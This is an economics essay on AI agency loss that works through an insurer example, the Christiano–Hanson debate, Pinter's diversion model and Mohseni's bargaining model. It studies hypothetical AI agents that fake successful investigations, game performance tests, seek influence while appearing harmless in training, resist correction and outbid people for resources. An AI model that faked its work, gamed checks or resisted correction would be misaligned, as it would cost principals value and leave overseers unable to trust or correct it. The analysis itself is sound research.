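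Proportional growth may overstate the loss when one agent does many tasks. Suppose the insurer gives the agent two claims and pays 3.57 only if both investigations succeed. The agent would lose the whole reward by failing on either claim, so it will be thorough on both. Its total rent is about 0.9, less than the 1.25 it would earn on a single claim. But this works only if the two investigations fail independently. Copies of one AI model are likely to make the same mistakes on similar claims, so the insurer would learn less from the second result than from the first.

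### When it reaches the bound

The loss equals the tolerance bound only if whoever controls the agents knows the insurer's fallback, can take as much as they like, and faces no rival. The table compares this case with the other two.

| AI-run value, $ million | Gap | Constant loss | Loss of one sixth | Loss at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.5 | 16.7 | 90 |
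| 1,000 | 100 | 2.5 | 166.7 | 990 |

The controller's uncertainty about the insurer's fallback gives the insurer little protection when the gap is large. Suppose the controller thinks the human department is equally likely to be worth 8, 10 or 12 million dollars. If the agents could deliver 15 million, the controller's best plan is to leave the insurer 10 million and risk losing the deal. If they could deliver 100 million, the deal is too valuable to risk, so the controller leaves the insurer 12 million and takes 88 million. The insurer gains 2 million on average from the controller's uncertainty but still loses nearly as much as the bound allows.

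A principal can also be stuck with a low payoff from an agent that knows nothing about its fallback. In the example with thorough and cursory investigations, the insurer loses at most 31 per cent of what a faithful agent would deliver, and with other probabilities the loss could approach but never reach half. This limit no longer holds when the agent has more than two levels of effort. Suppose success is worth 1,000 and the agent can choose among four levels, with the costs shown here.

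| Chance of success | Agent's cost | Value minus cost | Reward needed | Insurer keeps | Agent's rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 8.1 | 1.9 | 900 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 97.2 | 2.8 | 990 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 996.3 | 3.7 | 999 | 1 | 2.7 |

The insurer keeps 1 whichever level it pays for. Each better option raises what the two could produce together, and the agent gets the whole increase. At the highest level the insurer loses 73 per cent of what a faithful agent would deliver, and adding levels in the same way would push the share towards 100 per cent. The example is contrived, since the agent's costs take up almost all of the value, and computer scientists who study contracts use such examples to find worst cases. But it shows that contract theory puts no general ceiling on the share a principal can lose, even under the best contract available to it.

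Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw on economists' work on agents with several tasks, some harder to measure than others. Strong rewards for the measurable task pull the agent away from the rest, so the principal may do better to weaken those rewards. An insurer that rewards its agents for settling claims quickly may get fast, careless settlements. If it rewards speed less to prevent this, it gives up some of the speed its agents could have delivered. So the loss may grow faster than the value if most of what better agents add is in hard-to-measure work.

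### Christiano's scenario and Hanson's objection

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes how AI could go wrong because some goals are easier to measure than others. He argues that trial and error works well for persuading people but badly for helping them find out what is true. Machine learning would make society much better at reaching goals it can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, and these would drift away from what people care about, such as fewer crimes. People would notice and fix the measures for a while, until the system became too complicated to follow.

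In the second half of the scenario, training produces some systems that seek influence for its own sake. They would do well in training, because performing well is a good way to gain influence. They would make themselves useful and look harmless, and anyone trying to weed them out would need to understand the systems better than the systems understood the test. A war, cyberattack or natural disaster might then set off a chain of failures from which people could not recover. Christiano wrote that he did not know how often training would produce such systems, but he found it very plausible that it would by default.

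Hanson took Christiano to fear that as AI systems improved, agency loss would grow so much faster than the value that people would end up catastrophically worse off than before. He replied that he knew of no support for this in the research on agency. Economists have found that agency problems get worse when agents can hide more of what they know and do, when outcomes are noisier, when an agent has fewer substitutes, and when agents can coordinate. They have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Most of their models assume perfectly rational agents, and Hanson said these models typically produce modest rents.

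He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch who needs advisers to run a kingdom, and argued that it is far from obvious that the child does worse with cleverer advisers. He concluded that anyone who thinks AI agents are radically different has to make the case.

The hidden-effort model supports Hanson up to a point. Its agent already reasons perfectly, yet the insurer loses only 1.25. But a cleverer agent might also find actions the insurer never considered. Suppose it finds a way to fake a successful investigation at a cost of 0.1. It collects the reward of 2.5 and the insurer gets nothing of value, so the insurer is 2.5 worse off than if it had never assigned the claim. If success is worth 1,000, the agency loss rises from 1.25 to about 900. The agent is no more rational than before, but it now has an option the insurer doesn't know about.

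### Who enforces the contract?

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, discusses child monarchs in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019). Richard III, the appointed protector of the young Edward V of England, took his throne and probably had him killed. In Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, the chief administrator deposed the ten-year-old king Athitayawong after 36 days. The Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor of China under house arrest. Armstrong argues that economists mostly study agents whom courts, rivals or the police can punish, and that agents who can get away with betrayal sometimes betray their principals completely.

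One commenter objected that Armstrong had cherry-picked his cases. Armstrong gave no rates, the commenter said, and would need to show that advisers depose child rulers more often than adult ones before concluding that a gap in ability makes advisers more dangerous. Armstrong answered that he had mentioned children only because Hanson did, and that he meant deposition as an example of an agency problem that economists seldom list. The objection does not refute his argument, which is about what happens without enforcement rather than how often clever advisers rebel.

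The tolerance bound limits the loss only if the principal can withdraw the agent's authority and the agent then stops. Edward V could not dismiss his protector, so how much loss he would have accepted made no difference. An insurer renting agents from a software company can probably rely on both conditions today, because it can go to court if the company refuses to stop the agents.

Hanson's argument therefore covers AI agents only if something outside the contract restrains them. Armstrong thinks we can't count on institutions to detect and punish abuses by powerful future AI agents, but he leaves the question open.

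### Carlier and Davidson's reply

Carlier and Davidson examined the dispute in 2020 and asked Christiano whether his scenario really required enormous rents. He said it did not. AI agents would earn ordinary rents, and people would become richer in absolute terms unless a conflict followed. His concern was that the agents would together become rich and influential, whereas people previously had no competitor. He compared this with China's rise, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to war.

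On this account, most of the harm comes after the delegated work, when the agents use what they have gained. An insurer would bear a modest loss each year and have good reason to keep accepting it. This delay is a problem for the tolerance bound, but it also removes much of the disagreement with Hanson, because Christiano's scenario needs no unusual growth in the yearly loss.

How quickly the agents would gain influence depends on how the loss grows. If the loss stays at 2.5 million dollars while the insurer's AI-run value rises to a billion, the agents' share of the gains falls to almost nothing. If the loss stays at a sixth, and all of it is rent, the agents collect a sixth of the value of everything people hand over to them. Their share of the world's wealth would then grow only if people handed over more of the economy or the agents saved more of their income than people did. Neither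 side of the debate has estimated these quantities.

Christiano's fear also depends on the agents keeping what they gain. Carlier and Davidson point out that people may switch some AI systems off after each task, which would make it hard for those systems to save anything. The rent might also go to the agents' owners, as slave owners once took most of what slaves earned.

They also considered a scenario in which an AI system takes a catastrophic action its designers never thought of. The loss would arise while the agent did the delegated work, and it could be enormous. But almost all principal-agent models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, as the insurer did before its agent learned to fake a result. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that a model without this assumption is easy to write, but leads to disaster so directly that economists have had little interest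 in it. Modest rents in the standard models are therefore weak evidence about what happens when the principal overlooks something.

Carlier and Davidson also looked for models in which the principal is less capable than the agent. After searching for a long time and asking several contract theorists, they found two papers. Economists usually study firms dealing with less sophisticated workers or customers, so they tend to make the principal the smarter party. Hanson had drawn on a large body of research, but very little of it covers the case in dispute. In another discussion, a commenter asked Hanson for models that combine a boundedly rational principal with a perfectly rational agent, having found none on Google Scholar or in the five reviews he cited.

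Rents may instead be smaller, because AI systems are easy to copy and principals may be able to make many agents compete. But Hanson's own list of what makes agency harder suggests a reservation. Copies of one model may coordinate better than human workers do, and an auction among them would then do little to reduce rents.

On enforcement, Carlier and Davidson argued that people would promptly notice if AI agents broke their contracts and would stop using them. This is the participation constraint again, and it depends on people noticing. One commenter called the argument plausible but far from certain, and the agent that fakes its results is a reason for doubt, because people may not notice that it broke its contract.

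### Hanson's answers

Hanson replied in the comments that Carlier and Davidson had overstated his view. He had said only that people who expect AI to be radically different carry the burden of argument, not that the research provides strong evidence against high rents. He also thought that they had given up on unawareness too easily. Principals often overlook things, he argued, and economists would have had good reason to build better models if the ones that ignore this failed to explain many real cases. In his view, a critic must therefore either explain why AI agents would surprise us on a different scale from human agents or build the missing models.

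Carlier and Davidson accepted that the accident scenario implied a very different scale, and that this counts somewhat against the scenario. But they thought such a difference would follow naturally from a sudden, very large gap in intelligence. They also complained that models of unawareness teach little because the conclusions follow straight from the assumptions. Hanson answered that supply and demand is also a simple model and very useful.

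Hanson is right that a simple model can be useful, but the main difficulty with the unawareness model is that the modeler has to assume whether the agent will find a harmful action its principal has missed. The result depends on that assumption, so the research he cites doesn't show that the loss would stay proportional for agents far more capable than their principals, nor does it give a reason to expect catastrophe.

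Rauba and colleagues are closer to Hanson on whether the economics applies. They argue that economists had already defined counterparts to AI researchers' terms for hidden disobedience, such as "covert subversion". That makes the theory usable for AI agents, but we can't tell from it how large the loss will be.

Economists have also produced at least one model with a disastrous outcome. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe work by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. Some mutant machines copy themselves faster than the others. In every stable equilibrium the mutants take over, machines make only machines, and human consumption falls to zero. Market prices don't prevent this because buyers can't reliably tell the two types of machine apart.

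### Can prices keep AI agents at work?

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, asks what prices do when AI agents' goals stay fixed. In his model, firms own computing capacity and hand control of it to AI agents. Each agent splits the capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing performance tests without doing the work they are meant to measure. The agent values both its firm's profit, perhaps because revenue pays for its computing budget, and a "proxy score" from the unauthorised task. The owner knows this but cannot control how the agent uses the capacity.

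If $u$ is the useful capacity and $d$ the diverted capacity, a firm with a fixed workforce produces $T u^{\gamma}$, where $T$ measures productivity and $\gamma$ is below 1. The agent diverts capacity up to the point where the next unit would be worth as much to it in useful work:

$$m\,\gamma T u^{\gamma-1} = \frac{\psi}{d_0+d}$$

The left-hand side is the market value of a little more useful work, multiplied by $m$, the share of income the firm expects to keep after a possible disaster. The right-hand side is the extra proxy score from diverting a little more, which falls as diversion rises. The weight $\psi$ measures how much the agent values the score, and $d_0$ measures how quickly the score's appeal wears off.

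Useful work becomes more valuable as it becomes scarcer, which discourages agents from diverting capacity. With $\gamma$ at 0.2, as in Pinter's main example, halving the useful capacity raises the value of the next unit by 74 per cent. Most of this comes from diminishing returns inside the firm, since the rise would be 59 per cent if wages did not change. The rest comes from the labour market. When agents divert capacity, firms want fewer workers, wages fall, and the remaining useful capacity earns more because labour is cheaper. An agent with a misaligned goal may divert nothing if the return on useful work is high enough.

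The restraint weakens because diversion also puts everyone at risk. Pinter assumes that as agents divert more capacity in total, a common loss that destroys part of the economy's output becomes more likely. The probability of this loss is $1 - e^{-\xi X}$, where $X$ is total diversion and $\xi$ measures how dangerous diversion is. He mentions the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a sign that one firm's agents can harm others. The loss cuts firms' income but does not affect the agents' proxy scores. As it becomes more likely, useful work is worth less to the agents, so they divert more, which further raises the probability of the loss.

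This feedback can produce more than one equilibrium. If agents expect little diversion, they expect firms to keep most of their income, so they do mostly useful work. If they expect a lot of diversion, useful work has little appeal, so they divert a lot, as expected. Pinter's example, in which a loss destroys 99 per cent of output, has three equilibria. The figures for output and the chance of loss follow from his formulas, with output measured against an economy without diversion.

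| Capacity diverted | Chance of common loss | Output before the loss | Expected output left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 99% | 86% |
| 35% | 83% | 92% | 17% |
| 87% | 99% | 66% | 1.5% |

The equilibrium with 35 per cent diversion is unstable, because a small error in what agents expect would push the economy towards one of the two stable equilibria. People live quite well in one of these and near ruin in the other, though the agents have the same goals in both. The agents' weight on the proxy score is 0.023 in this example. If it rises above about 0.027, only the bad equilibrium remains, so a modest change in the agents' goals could cause a huge change in the loss.

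### Better agents or more of them

Pinter does not model the gap between AI-run and human-run value, but his formulas imply that its effect on the loss depends on how the gap widens. If each unit of useful capacity becomes ten times as productive and nothing else changes, the market value of useful work rises tenfold. Agents then divert nothing in the only equilibrium, so the loss falls as the gap grows. If the appeal of the proxy score also rises tenfold, agents divert the same shares as before and the loss grows in proportion to the value, as Hanson conjectured.

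More capacity has the opposite effect. If firms double their capacity in the same example and each agent still values the proxy score as before, only one equilibrium remains, in which agents divert about 94 per cent of the capacity. Output before the common loss is a third lower than in the good equilibrium at the original capacity. This is an extreme case, since Pinter chose the numbers to illustrate multiple equilibria.

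In a milder example from one of his extensions, AI agents take over tasks from people while capacity stays fixed. As the share of tasks that need human labour falls from 65 to 55 per cent, output rises by 5 per cent and wages fall by 11 per cent. Diversion falls from 11.4 to 6.6 per cent of capacity, because the agents' useful work becomes more rewarding. Pinter notes that firms might respond by installing more capacity, which could cancel the improvement.

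In another extension, one provider controls the agents of many firms, much as a software company might run the agents of the insurer and its competitors. Diversion is more attractive to this provider because it lowers the wages its clients pay, but less attractive because it puts all of them at risk. Putting more firms under one provider can therefore raise or lower the loss.

Firms in the model can't produce anything without AI, so they can't give it up, and there is no limit in the model on the loss they accept. Adding a human fallback might not get them out of the bad equilibrium. Before the common loss, they still produce two thirds of full output there, and an owner who could earn half of the full profit with human workers would do better to stay with AI. If the common loss fell equally on firms that use people, the risk of it would not give any single firm a reason to leave either.

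### Too much capacity, or too little

Pinter then lets owners choose how much capacity to install. Each owner anticipates what its own agents will do but ignores its effect on wages and on the risk to others. In an economy with a single sector, owners install too much if diversion is positive and the feedback from risk is not too strong. When all firms expand, wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and encourages diversion. The added diversion makes the common loss more likely, which encourages still more diversion. In his numerical example, owners install 1 unit of capacity, but people would be best off with about 0.86.

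With two sectors, the answer can reverse. Suppose one sector makes software and the other devices, and buyers want both. If device makers expand, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, so the software agents shift capacity back to useful work. In Pinter's example, the software agents divert 61 per cent of their capacity and the device agents 0.25 per cent, and a small expansion in devices lowers total diversion and makes people better off. The expansion made people better off in 25 of the 27 combinations of agents' reward weights he tried. In 11 of those 25, total diversion rose, but the extra production outweighed the extra risk.

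In his main two-sector example, a small charge on software capacity makes people better off, while the same charge on devices makes them worse off. A charge on both helps in all 27 combinations. The result depends on buyers finding it hard to replace one product with the other. If they can switch easily enough, expanding one product no longer reduces total diversion, and the argument for less capacity applies again.

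Paying to check the agents also has mixed effects. Checking makes the proxy score harder to earn, so each firm's agents divert less. But when all firms check more, they produce more and bid up wages, which makes useful work less profitable and undoes part of the benefit. More checking doesn't always leave people better off. In the one-sector model, shifting a little spending from new capacity to checking does leave them better off, because useful output stays about the same while diversion and the risk of a common loss fall.

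### Numbers from language models

Whether the economy is near the good equilibrium or at risk of the bad one depends on how strongly agents value the proxy score, how dangerous diversion is, and how much a common loss would destroy. Nobody has measured these. Pinter asked each of four large language models (recent versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok) three times for plausible values in an imagined population of 10,000 software firms over one year.

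The central answers imply a single equilibrium in which agents divert between 1 and 6.6 per cent of capacity, with a 0.1 to 1.3 per cent chance of a common loss in the year. The risk of that loss raises diversion by at most 0.13 percentage points. If these numbers were right, prices would be limiting the loss well.

They are weak evidence, however. Most of the answers directly stated how much capacity agents would divert if there were no common risk, so the low diversion is mostly an input, as Pinter acknowledges. The twelve answers also aren't independent, since they come from four systems that probably learned from much of the same text. Pinter could not verify the exact versions or settings of the models, and he chose the remaining parameters himself.

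In two of the 36 scenarios that the language models supplied, the chance of a common loss is much higher, at about 68 and 83 per cent. All 36 have a single equilibrium. Pinter could produce three equilibria by combining values from within the range of one answer, though no language model had proposed that combination. He suggests estimating the economic model from data on how much capacity AI agents actually divert and how they respond to prices and to firms' reward rules.

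## Can a principal rationally end up worse off than before AI?

So far the insurer's fallback has been a human-run department worth 10 million dollars a year, the same as before anyone used AI agents. That value can fall if rival insurers adopt AI agents, settle claims within minutes and cut their premiums, because customers will leave an insurer that still does everything with people. Suppose the human-run department would then be worth only 4 million dollars a year.

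Competition also reduces what the AI agents are worth. An insurer could keep most of the savings if it were the only one using them. Once its rivals use them too, it has to pass much of the savings on to customers, so faithful agents might bring it 11 million instead of 15 million.

| What rivals use | Human-run value (H), $ million | AI-run value (A), $ million | Largest loss accepted, $ million | Insurer's payoff at that loss, $ million |
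|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| AI agents | 4 | 11 | 7 | 4 |

After its rivals adopt AI agents, the insurer will accept a loss of 7 million a year and can end up with 4 million, which is 6 million less than it earned before AI. It is right to keep its agents because no alternative, including going back to people, would earn it more than 4 million.

Write $B$ for what the principal earned before AI. It is worse off than before AI, and still right to stay, whenever

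$$A - B < L \le A - H + E$$

For the insurer, this covers every loss between 1 million and 7 million dollars. The range is $B - H + E$ wide, so it disappears if the fallback is still worth what the principal used to earn and leaving is free. The gap that matters for the insurer's decision is 11/4, or 2.75. Someone who measured it from the insurer's old accounts would get 1.1 and wrongly expect the insurer to leave once it lost more than 1 million dollars.

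Armies are an extreme case, because an army's value depends almost entirely on how strong its opponent is. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a modern force without AI would be outmatched, so governments would have little choice but to rely on automated defence. Two equal armies that both adopt AI may be no safer than before. Each would still accept considerable agency loss from its AI systems before giving them up, and any such loss would leave it worse off than when neither army had AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect companies to face similar pressure to supervise AI less closely, since those that keep strict human oversight would lose out to those that hand over more control.

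Rivals can also harm a firm without taking any of its customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry whose laid-off workers spend less on its products. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving but, with $N$ firms in the industry, bears only one $N$th of the lost sales. Each firm therefore automates more than would be best for all of them, whatever the others do and even though every firm foresees the result.

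In their illustrative example, AI does for 30 dollars a task that costs 100 in wages, and each automated task costs the industry 35 dollars in sales. Suppose there are many firms, and integrating AI gets harder at a rate that leads each to automate 70 per cent of its tasks. For every 100 dollars of its old wage bill, a firm then saves 49 dollars, spends 24.50 on integration and loses 24.50 in sales, so it ends up where it started. A firm that refused to automate would still lose the 24.50 in sales and save nothing. Each firm will therefore accept an agency loss of up to 24.50, even though any loss leaves it worse off than before AI. If every firm had automated only 35 per cent of its tasks, each would be about 6 dollars better off than before AI.

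Here the rivals' automation hurts firms with and without AI equally, as Pinter's common loss would, so it lowers the firm's payoff without raising the tolerance bound. The example also assumes that workers spend half their income on the industry's own products, which might be reasonable for a whole economy but is too high for insurance.

The insurer's fallback can also get worse because of changes inside the company. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI infrastructure to power grids, which nobody can switch off without immense cost. Outsiders can also weaken the fallback. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) analyses platforms that can block their users' AI agents after the users have built their work around them. The formula already covers these changes. Permanently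 lost skills lower H and the cost of rebuilding a department raises E, but the same damage should count only once. If H fell from 4 to 3 million and leaving cost 2 million a year, the bound on agency loss would rise from 7 to 10 million, and the insurer could end up with 1 million.

### Paying to avoid being left out

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited a large nuclear arsenal. The United States and Russia had no use for the weapons but feared that other countries might get them. In 1994 Ukraine received 350 million dollars in American economic aid and another 350 million to help dismantle the weapons, and Russia reportedly cancelled about 900 million dollars of Ukrainian debt. In *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996) ask how much a seller can earn when its customers fear each other's purchases.

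"How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons" models a seller with one good, where any buyer who doesn't get it suffers a loss that depends on who does. Buyers can refuse to take part, but they still suffer the loss if a rival gets the good. The seller can threaten to sell to the rival a buyer fears most if that buyer refuses. It can therefore charge the buyer who gets the good for both the buyer's own gain and the loss the buyer would have suffered if that rival had got it. If the harm to others is large enough compared with the gains, the seller does best by keeping the good and charging every buyer for not selling it.

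The insurer's reasoning is much the same even though a software company can sell AI agents to everybody. Compared with before AI, faithful agents would gain the insurer 1 million dollars a year, and being the only insurer without them would cost it 6 million, so it will give up as much as 7 million to have them. Suppose there are two insurers and the agents are counted at what they cost to run. The company could collect 6 million from each insurer for keeping its agents off the market, but it would collect 7 million from each by selling to both. The insurers' combined earnings would fall from 20 million to 8 million. Of the company's 14 million, 2 million would come from the extra value of AI-run work and 12 million from what the insurers used to earn.

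The company might take this money through its price or through the way its agents behave. For the insurers the total is what counts.

Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, works out the general case of one party making public offers to many others. A buyer $i$ accepts if

$$u_i(x) - t_i \ge u_i(0, x_{-i})$$

where $x$ lists what everyone buys, $t_i$ is the buyer's payment, and the right-hand side is what the buyer would have if it bought nothing while all the others bought. The seller raises each payment until the two sides are equal. Its profit is then the total value that it and the buyers create, minus the sum of the buyers' fallbacks, so it gains from anything that makes those fallbacks worse. When sales harm those who don't buy, and the total value depends only on how much the seller sells overall, Segal shows that the seller will sell at least as much as would be best for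 it and the buyers together, and may sell more.

Suppose faithful agents were worth only 9 million to each insurer once both had them, perhaps because the insurers spent the savings on advertising against each other. Each would still pay up to 5 million to avoid falling to 4 million, so the company would sell to both. The insurers and the company would together have 18 million, 2 million less than before AI. This total leaves out the insurers' customers, who may gain from lower premiums. Segal notes that his notion of efficiency likewise ignores anyone who is not a party to the contracts.

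Two insurers that trusted each other could both refuse to buy and stay at 10 million. If faithful agents are again worth 11 million and the price is 7 million, an insurer that expects the other to buy gets 4 million whether it buys or refuses. If it expects the other to refuse, it gets 8 million by buying and 10 million by refusing. Segal notes that such games can have several equilibria and that the buyers may prefer a different one from the seller.

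But the company can respond by cutting its price. At any price below 5 million, each insurer does better to buy, whatever the other does, so the company can charge just under 5 million and leave both with a little over 6 million. It can earn more by charging one insurer that price and the other 7 million, since the second knows that the first will accept. In Jehiel and colleagues' model too, all buyers would gain by staying out together, but any one of them would then gain by breaking the agreement. Antitrust penalties may also keep buyers from paying one another to stay out.

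### Mohseni's two benchmarks

The insurer's fallback fell because of what its rivals did. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, considers a world in which AI systems lower the fallback of people in general. He compares what people get with two benchmarks. The no-interaction baseline is what they would have without AI, which he takes to be what they had before it. The disagreement point is what they get if they and the AI systems fail to agree.

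Bargaining guarantees people only what they would get without an agreement (the disagreement point), which can be less than they had before AI. This doesn't require a war, because AI systems that can outbid people for land, energy and materials would also leave them with less. A peaceful agreement can then be better for both sides than no agreement, yet leave people worse off than if AI had never existed.

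In Mohseni's model, people and AI divide one unit of resources. A share $x$ gives people a payoff of $1 - e^{-sx}$, where $s$ measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people have all the resources and $s$ is 1, so their payoff is about 0.63. If AI triples $s$, people get the same payoff from a third of the resources. In general, they need a share $x_h = 1/s$ to be as well off as before.

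The AI relies on people for labour, institutions and infrastructure, and it is fully productive only if they get at least a share $\bar{x}$. Otherwise it produces a fraction $\theta$ of what it could. This fraction measures the AI's independence and ranges from 0, if it can produce nothing without people, to 1, if it doesn't need them.

Consider an AI that does not care about people. With capability $\kappa$, it can take all the resources and produce $\kappa\theta$ alone, or leave people a share $x$ and produce $\kappa(1-x)$ with their help. It prefers to cooperate only if $x$ is below $1-\theta$. A division that leaves both sides above their baselines therefore exists only if

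$$\theta < 1 - \max(\bar{x},\, x_h)$$

If people need a third of the resources to be as well off as before, and $\bar{x}$ is smaller than that, such a division exists until the AI can produce two thirds of its output without them. Greater capability doesn't change this threshold, because it raises what the AI gets with people's help and what it gets alone in the same proportion. The division would still exist if the AI were a thousand times as capable but just as dependent on people.

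People also have leverage if they can do damage. Suppose a breakdown would cost the AI a fraction $\gamma$ of what it could produce with all the resources at full productivity. People can then stay above their baseline only if $x_h$ is less than $1-\theta+\gamma$. Once the AI is fully independent, this limit falls to $\gamma$, so people who need a third of the resources would have to be able to destroy more than a third of the AI's potential output. If the damage they can do is fixed in absolute terms, $\gamma$ shrinks as the AI becomes more productive.

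The parties may not agree on a good division even if one exists. Mohseni uses Nash's solution with unequal weights. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, people get either their disagreement payoff or the payment that keeps them productive, whichever is more. Suppose people would lose half of what they had before AI in a breakdown, and need only 5 per cent of the resources to stay productive. They would then end up with half of what they had, even if the AI could do nothing without them. The fraction that people lose in a breakdown, which Mohseni calls $\delta$, corresponds to the insurer's fall from 10 million to 4 million.

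He solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. In 62 per cent of them, some division would leave both people and the AI better off than they would be without each other, but the agreement people reached with an uncaring AI did this in only 37 per cent. He attributes the difference to the AI's bargaining power. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges he chose and are not probabilities. In an example where AI gradually becomes more capable and more independent, people fall below their baseline when the AI's independence is about a third, although a better agreement remains possible until it reaches two thirds.

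### What the model assumes

These conditions follow from the model, but the prediction that people will lose their leverage depends on further assumptions. Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it becomes more independent and gains bargaining power, people would lose more in a breakdown, and the losses they can impose on AI shrink relative to its output. He acknowledges that the first might not happen if new tasks for people keep appearing.

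He also argues that an independent AI would have to be almost perfectly aligned with people to leave them above their baseline. This depends on the AI's goals being insatiable, meaning that as it becomes more capable, extra resources become more and more valuable to it compared with what people could do with them. None of the 16,384 combinations required near-perfect alignment when he dropped this assumption, compared with 42 per cent when he kept it.

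Most of the results treat humanity as one party. If any of several similar groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut each other and each gets only its disagreement payoff, however badly the AI needs the input. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 per cent of people control an input such as computing power. They stay above their baseline until the AI is 92 per cent independent, even if it doesn't care about them. Everyone else stays above their baseline only if the AI cares about people a good deal, even when it is only half independent. The groups differ because the example assumes that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict.

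An insurer that refuses AI agents only leaves more customers to its rivals, but humanity as a whole can refuse to move to a world in which its fallback is worse, as long as people can still stop the development of more independent AI. The AI would then have reason to promise them good terms, but a promise is worth little if nobody can enforce it once the AI is stronger. People may therefore stop a change that could have benefited both sides. In Mohseni's numerical example with an uncaring AI, this happens in 65 per cent of the possible later situations.

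### Does trade keep both sides better off?

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, whose proposal Mohseni discusses, expect trade to protect people. They would give AI systems the right to make contracts and own property, so that people and AI could trade repeatedly and both gain. Their proposal is meant for the period in which AI still depends on people. It sets aside the most capable systems, which might need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from attacking them.

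Even in that period, the gain from trade is a gain over not trading. If the insurer loses 6 million dollars a year to agency loss, it still gains by using the agents, because it gets 5 million with them and would get 4 million without them. But it is 5 million worse off than before AI. Mohseni's result about bargaining power describes the same possibility for people dealing with an AI that depends on them.

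The economics writer Noah Smith makes a related argument that people might have well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, because the amount of AI is limited and it would go where its advantage was greatest. He allows an exception if the energy that keeps people alive could be used to make more AI. Mohseni replies that this shows only that people add something to what AI produces. To stay above their baseline, they must add more than the share of resources they need.

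Matthew Barnett argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. People who care only about consumption would take few resources to satisfy, so an AI with limited goals would gain little by taking what they have. Mohseni accepts much of this. If the AI can get all it wants without taking anything from people, they keep their baseline when bargaining fails. He adds that people may value being able to correct the AI, and that an AI that values its own goals would resist correction unless it cared enough about people.

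The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether very capable AI would want the land, energy and materials that people use. Barnett's argument is persuasive for an AI with modest goals, but less so for one that can use any amount of resources, because it could use even the small share left to people. Economic growth could shrink the share people need, but they will always need some food, land and energy. Mohseni treats people's loss in a breakdown as a free parameter and does not estimate it, so we cannot use his model to work out how far below their old position they might fall.

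The insurer bargains with a software company rather than with an AI, and it can buy from someone else. Humanity as a whole might not have that protection.

### A second supplier

Once rivals use AI, a second company's agents can be a much better fallback than people. If those agents would bring the insurer 9 million dollars a year, after subtracting 1 million lost through their own faults and 0.5 million in switching costs, the insurer will accept a loss of at most 2 million from its present agents, down from 7 million when its fallback was people.

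This protection depends on the two companies' agents failing in different ways. Suppose both kinds pay too readily when a claimant threatens to complain, and that this costs the insurer $c$ a year whichever it uses. Let $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ be the losses from the faults that only the first or only the second company's agents have, $A_1$ and $A_2$ the values of faithful agents from each company, and $E_s$ the cost of switching. The insurer stays with the first company if

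$$A_1 - c - \ell_1 \ge A_2 - c - \ell_2 - E_s$$

The shared loss $c$ cancels, leaving $\ell_1 \le A_1 - A_2 + \ell_2 + E_s$, so it gives the insurer no reason to change suppliers, however large it is. Only the human fallback limits $c$, through the condition $c + \ell_1 \le A_1 - H + E$.

If the shared fault costs 5 million and the first company's own faults cost 0.5 million, the insurer gets 5.5 million by staying with that company. It would get only 4 million by switching to the second company or by using its own people. It therefore stays, and earns little more than half of what it did before AI despite having two suppliers to choose from.

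Two companies that build their agents on the same model are likely to share faults, and Mohseni notes that copies of one model, or systems run by one developer, may also bargain as one party. If the faults differ, the insurer can have one company's agents check the other's work, which reduces the actual loss as well as the loss it would accept. A department of people may therefore be worth keeping if they would catch mistakes that both suppliers' agents make, even when a second supplier looks like the better fallback.

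Competition among AI systems can raise people's share only so far in Mohseni's model too. AIs competing to work with people bid up that share until the winner gains nothing, but never beyond $1-\theta$. An AI that can produce 80 per cent of its output alone will give people at most a fifth of the resources, which is too little if they need a third. Competition among suppliers can likewise let the insurer keep the whole value of faithful agents, but if rivalry with other insurers has cut that value from 10 million to 9 million, more suppliers won't bring it back up.

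### The supplier's price

The 11 million dollars counts the insurer's agents at what they cost to run. If the supplier adds a margin $m$, the bound becomes

$$L \le A - m - H + E$$

With a margin of 4 million, the insurer will accept an agency loss of up to 3 million before it goes back to people. With a margin of 7 million, any agency loss makes people the better choice. So an insurer will tolerate more agency loss from agents that are cheaper to rent.

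A supplier that could charge each customer the most it would pay would have good reason to make its agents faithful. If the agents waste 3 million, the supplier can charge the insurer at most 4 million. Each dollar of waste it removes lets it raise the price by a dollar without losing the customer. The insurer would be left with 4 million whether or not the supplier removed the waste, but removing it would bring the insurer's agency loss close to zero.

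But suppliers often charge everyone the same price, even though customers' gaps differ. Suppose three insurers would give up at most 3, 7 and 12 million a year for the agents. A margin of 3 million earns the supplier 9 million from all three, a margin of 7 million earns 14 million from two of them, and a margin of 12 million earns 12 million from one. The supplier therefore sets its margin at 7 million, and the insurer with the largest gap can lose another 5 million a year through its agents before it has reason to leave.

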